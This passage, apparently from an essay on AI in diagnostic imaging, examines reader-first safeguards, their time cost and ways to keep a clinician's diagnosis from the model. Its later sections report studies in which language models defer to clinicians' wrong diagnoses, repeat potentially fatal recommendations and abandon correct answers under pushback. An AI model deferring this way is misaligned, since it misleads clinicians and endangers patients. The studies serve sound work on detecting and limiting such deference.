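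If a feature that had strongly influenced the model wasn't on the experts' list of relevant features for the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it in the explanation with a less influential one that was. This makes an explanation more plausible, but it can also remove a strange reason that would have alerted a physician to a mistake. The study can't show whether this happened, because it measured opinions of the explanations, not whether they helped physicians reject a wrong diagnosis.

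### Doctors' objection that safeguards take time

Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, studied ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. The hospital's AI system colours each image green, yellow or red according to how many small lesions it detects. When all of a patient's images were green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15, saving about 100 seconds over a patient's ten images. But the system detects only two kinds of lesion, and one doctor recalled that it had labelled an image green despite a large tumour.

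The researchers then gave six ophthalmologists a prototype with three safeguards:

- Doctors examined the images and recorded an assessment before seeing the AI's output.
- If they found something abnormal, they had to write down their reasons.
- If they found nothing but the AI did, the system displayed the AI's finding and let them reconsider.

Three of the six doubted that the safeguards would make their diagnoses more accurate. The other three thought they would, but expected them to slow the work down. One said hiding the colours would force her to analyse every image from scratch, and another thought writing reasons would only prolong the work. Four thought the third safeguard was the most useful for catching missed details, although some disliked the idea of a less capable system checking their work. These are opinions about a prototype, and Bach and colleagues did not measure its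 effect on accuracy or speed.

The prototype also allowed false confirmation. If neither the doctor nor the AI found anything, a message told the doctor that the AI agreed, so if both had missed a tumour, the message would wrongly reassure the doctor. The doctor didn't have to give reasons, and the system offered no opposing view.

It is unclear how much time readers would lose by examining a scan before seeing the AI's output. Kim and colleagues found that AI reduced the average time for reading a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds when readers examined its marks first. That saves about 43 minutes over 60 scans, and some of this saving might be lost if readers examined the scans first. But the two radiologists in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* were slower with AI. One's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds and the other's from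 89 to 103. Fogliato and colleagues' reader-first radiologists took about as long as the AI-first group, though their times varied widely. Everett and colleagues' physicians took about a minute longer per case when they went first, but this difference wasn't significant.

Bach and colleagues suggest using such safeguards periodically rather than constantly. That would limit the delay while still sometimes making doctors form their own view. But it wouldn't protect patients on other days, when doctors are likely to be hurried. Pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied slightly more on the AI under time pressure.

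If clinicians are meant to read an image before seeing the AI result, the system would need to hide that result in the list of waiting cases as well as in the image viewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that tagged examinations as "normal" in this list, so radiologists could see the tag before opening a mammogram. Some read the "normal" examinations as a group in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest.

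### Recording the features before and after the label

A reader-first arrangement would show more about the label's influence if it recorded features as well as diagnoses. Doctors would record the features they see and their diagnosis, then see the AI's label and record both again. The software would keep both versions and the time of each change. Suppose Dr A first lists a hazy patch, a blunted corner and an enlarged heart, then sees the label "pneumonia" and removes the enlarged heart from the list. The two lists would show that change, but a final report alone would not.

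A changed explanation wouldn't prove that the label was responsible, because the paediatric radiologists in the bronchiolitis study often changed several of the features they reported when they reread a film without any label. Researchers would need a crossed design with an extra group that rereads without a label. If doctors removed the heart from their explanations more often after a wrong label than after no label, the label would be the likely cause. Doctors may also defend what they have already written, so researchers would need a separate AI-first group to measure the label's effect on a fresh reading.

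Researchers have tested parts of this sequence. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists recorded findings before and after seeing an AI's output, but the AI flagged those same findings. A radiologist who added one was accepting the AI's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether a diagnosis such as "pneumonia" changes the features a radiologist reports. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), clinicians recorded their reasoning about written cases that already described the patients' signs, then read an AI response and revised their answers.

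*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a small study in which two radiologists read ten CT scans alone and then with an AI model's reasoning and draft report. The researchers collected ratings of the output's quality, usefulness and influence. The radiologists could copy and edit the draft, so a second list of features might have included some they had left in from the draft. None of these studies combined separate lists of features with deliberately wrong diagnoses and a group that reread the images without a label.

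The full sequence would be too slow for every patient, but a hospital could use it on a sample of cases. The hospital could compare the lists for cases in which the AI later proved wrong, so it wouldn't need to plant errors in real care. Without random assignment, this audit couldn't prove cause, but it could show which features doctors often drop or add after seeing a particular label.

### Keeping the clinician's diagnosis from the model

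Having the doctor read first creates another problem if the software passes the doctor's diagnosis to the AI, because the AI's answer may then depend on it. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to disregard these answers, but in a sample of 29 of these cases, its own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI answered first.

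The doctor may take this agreement as confirmation. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases, and an independent AI agrees with 90% of the doctor's correct diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones. When they agree, the doctor is right about 95% of the time. If the AI has seen the diagnosis and agrees with 97% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the figure is only about 87%. The AI now agrees more often, but its agreement is worth less. (These figures are invented too.)

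Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published case records. Each model analysed a case alone and then with a simulated clinician's reasoning. In one condition, the models received an expert's list of diagnoses that included the correct one. In the other, the list omitted the correct diagnosis and came with next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, some of them harmful. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

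The share of cases in which models listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points with expert input, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from it. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points and one version of Gemini 3 Pro had no drop.

Models also repeated harmful recommendations. The researchers ran each case 20 times, and clinicians rated how much harm each step could cause. On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run, and 5% in more than half of the runs. Discarding steps that appeared in fewer than half of the runs would remove most of these potentially fatal steps, but also about a fifth of the helpful steps experts suggested.

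Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure also helped. Misleading input had reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The statement closed this gap and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

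Models can adopt a user's wrong opinion about an image as well as about a written case. In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 24 older models 2,122 medical images with prompts that suggested a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the suggested answer 46% of the time and GPT-4.1 59%. These figures probably overstate the effect of the prompts, because they include cases in which the model would have made the same mistake anyway and because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked in early trials.

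The source of the information may also matter. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study of an AI system for mammograms, reports that the system's deference to false findings depended on who had supposedly supplied them. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed no such difference. If the result holds more widely, AI systems could be especially likely to repeat a senior doctor's mistaken diagnosis, which would then look like an independent second opinion.

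Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's own list of diagnoses before entering theirs, at least with models that readily agree with the user. Doctors can do this and still read the image before seeing the AI's answer. The software would run the model on the case and save its answer, hidden until the doctor had recorded features and a diagnosis. The model would receive the doctor's reasoning only after that, and would compare it with its own answer.

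An AI model can still abandon a correct diagnosis when it discusses the case with a clinician. GPT-4o did so 97% of the time when simulated clinicians argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at greater length did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they had been wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about a quarter of the time. Saving the model's first answer lets the doctor see whether the diagnosis changed during the discussion.

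The model still needs the patient's symptoms, which can contain information that isn't in the image. For the breathless woman, the software could give the model her age, her shortness of breath and the fact that she was lying in bed for the X-ray, but withhold the referrer's mention of pneumonia until the model had produced its first answer.
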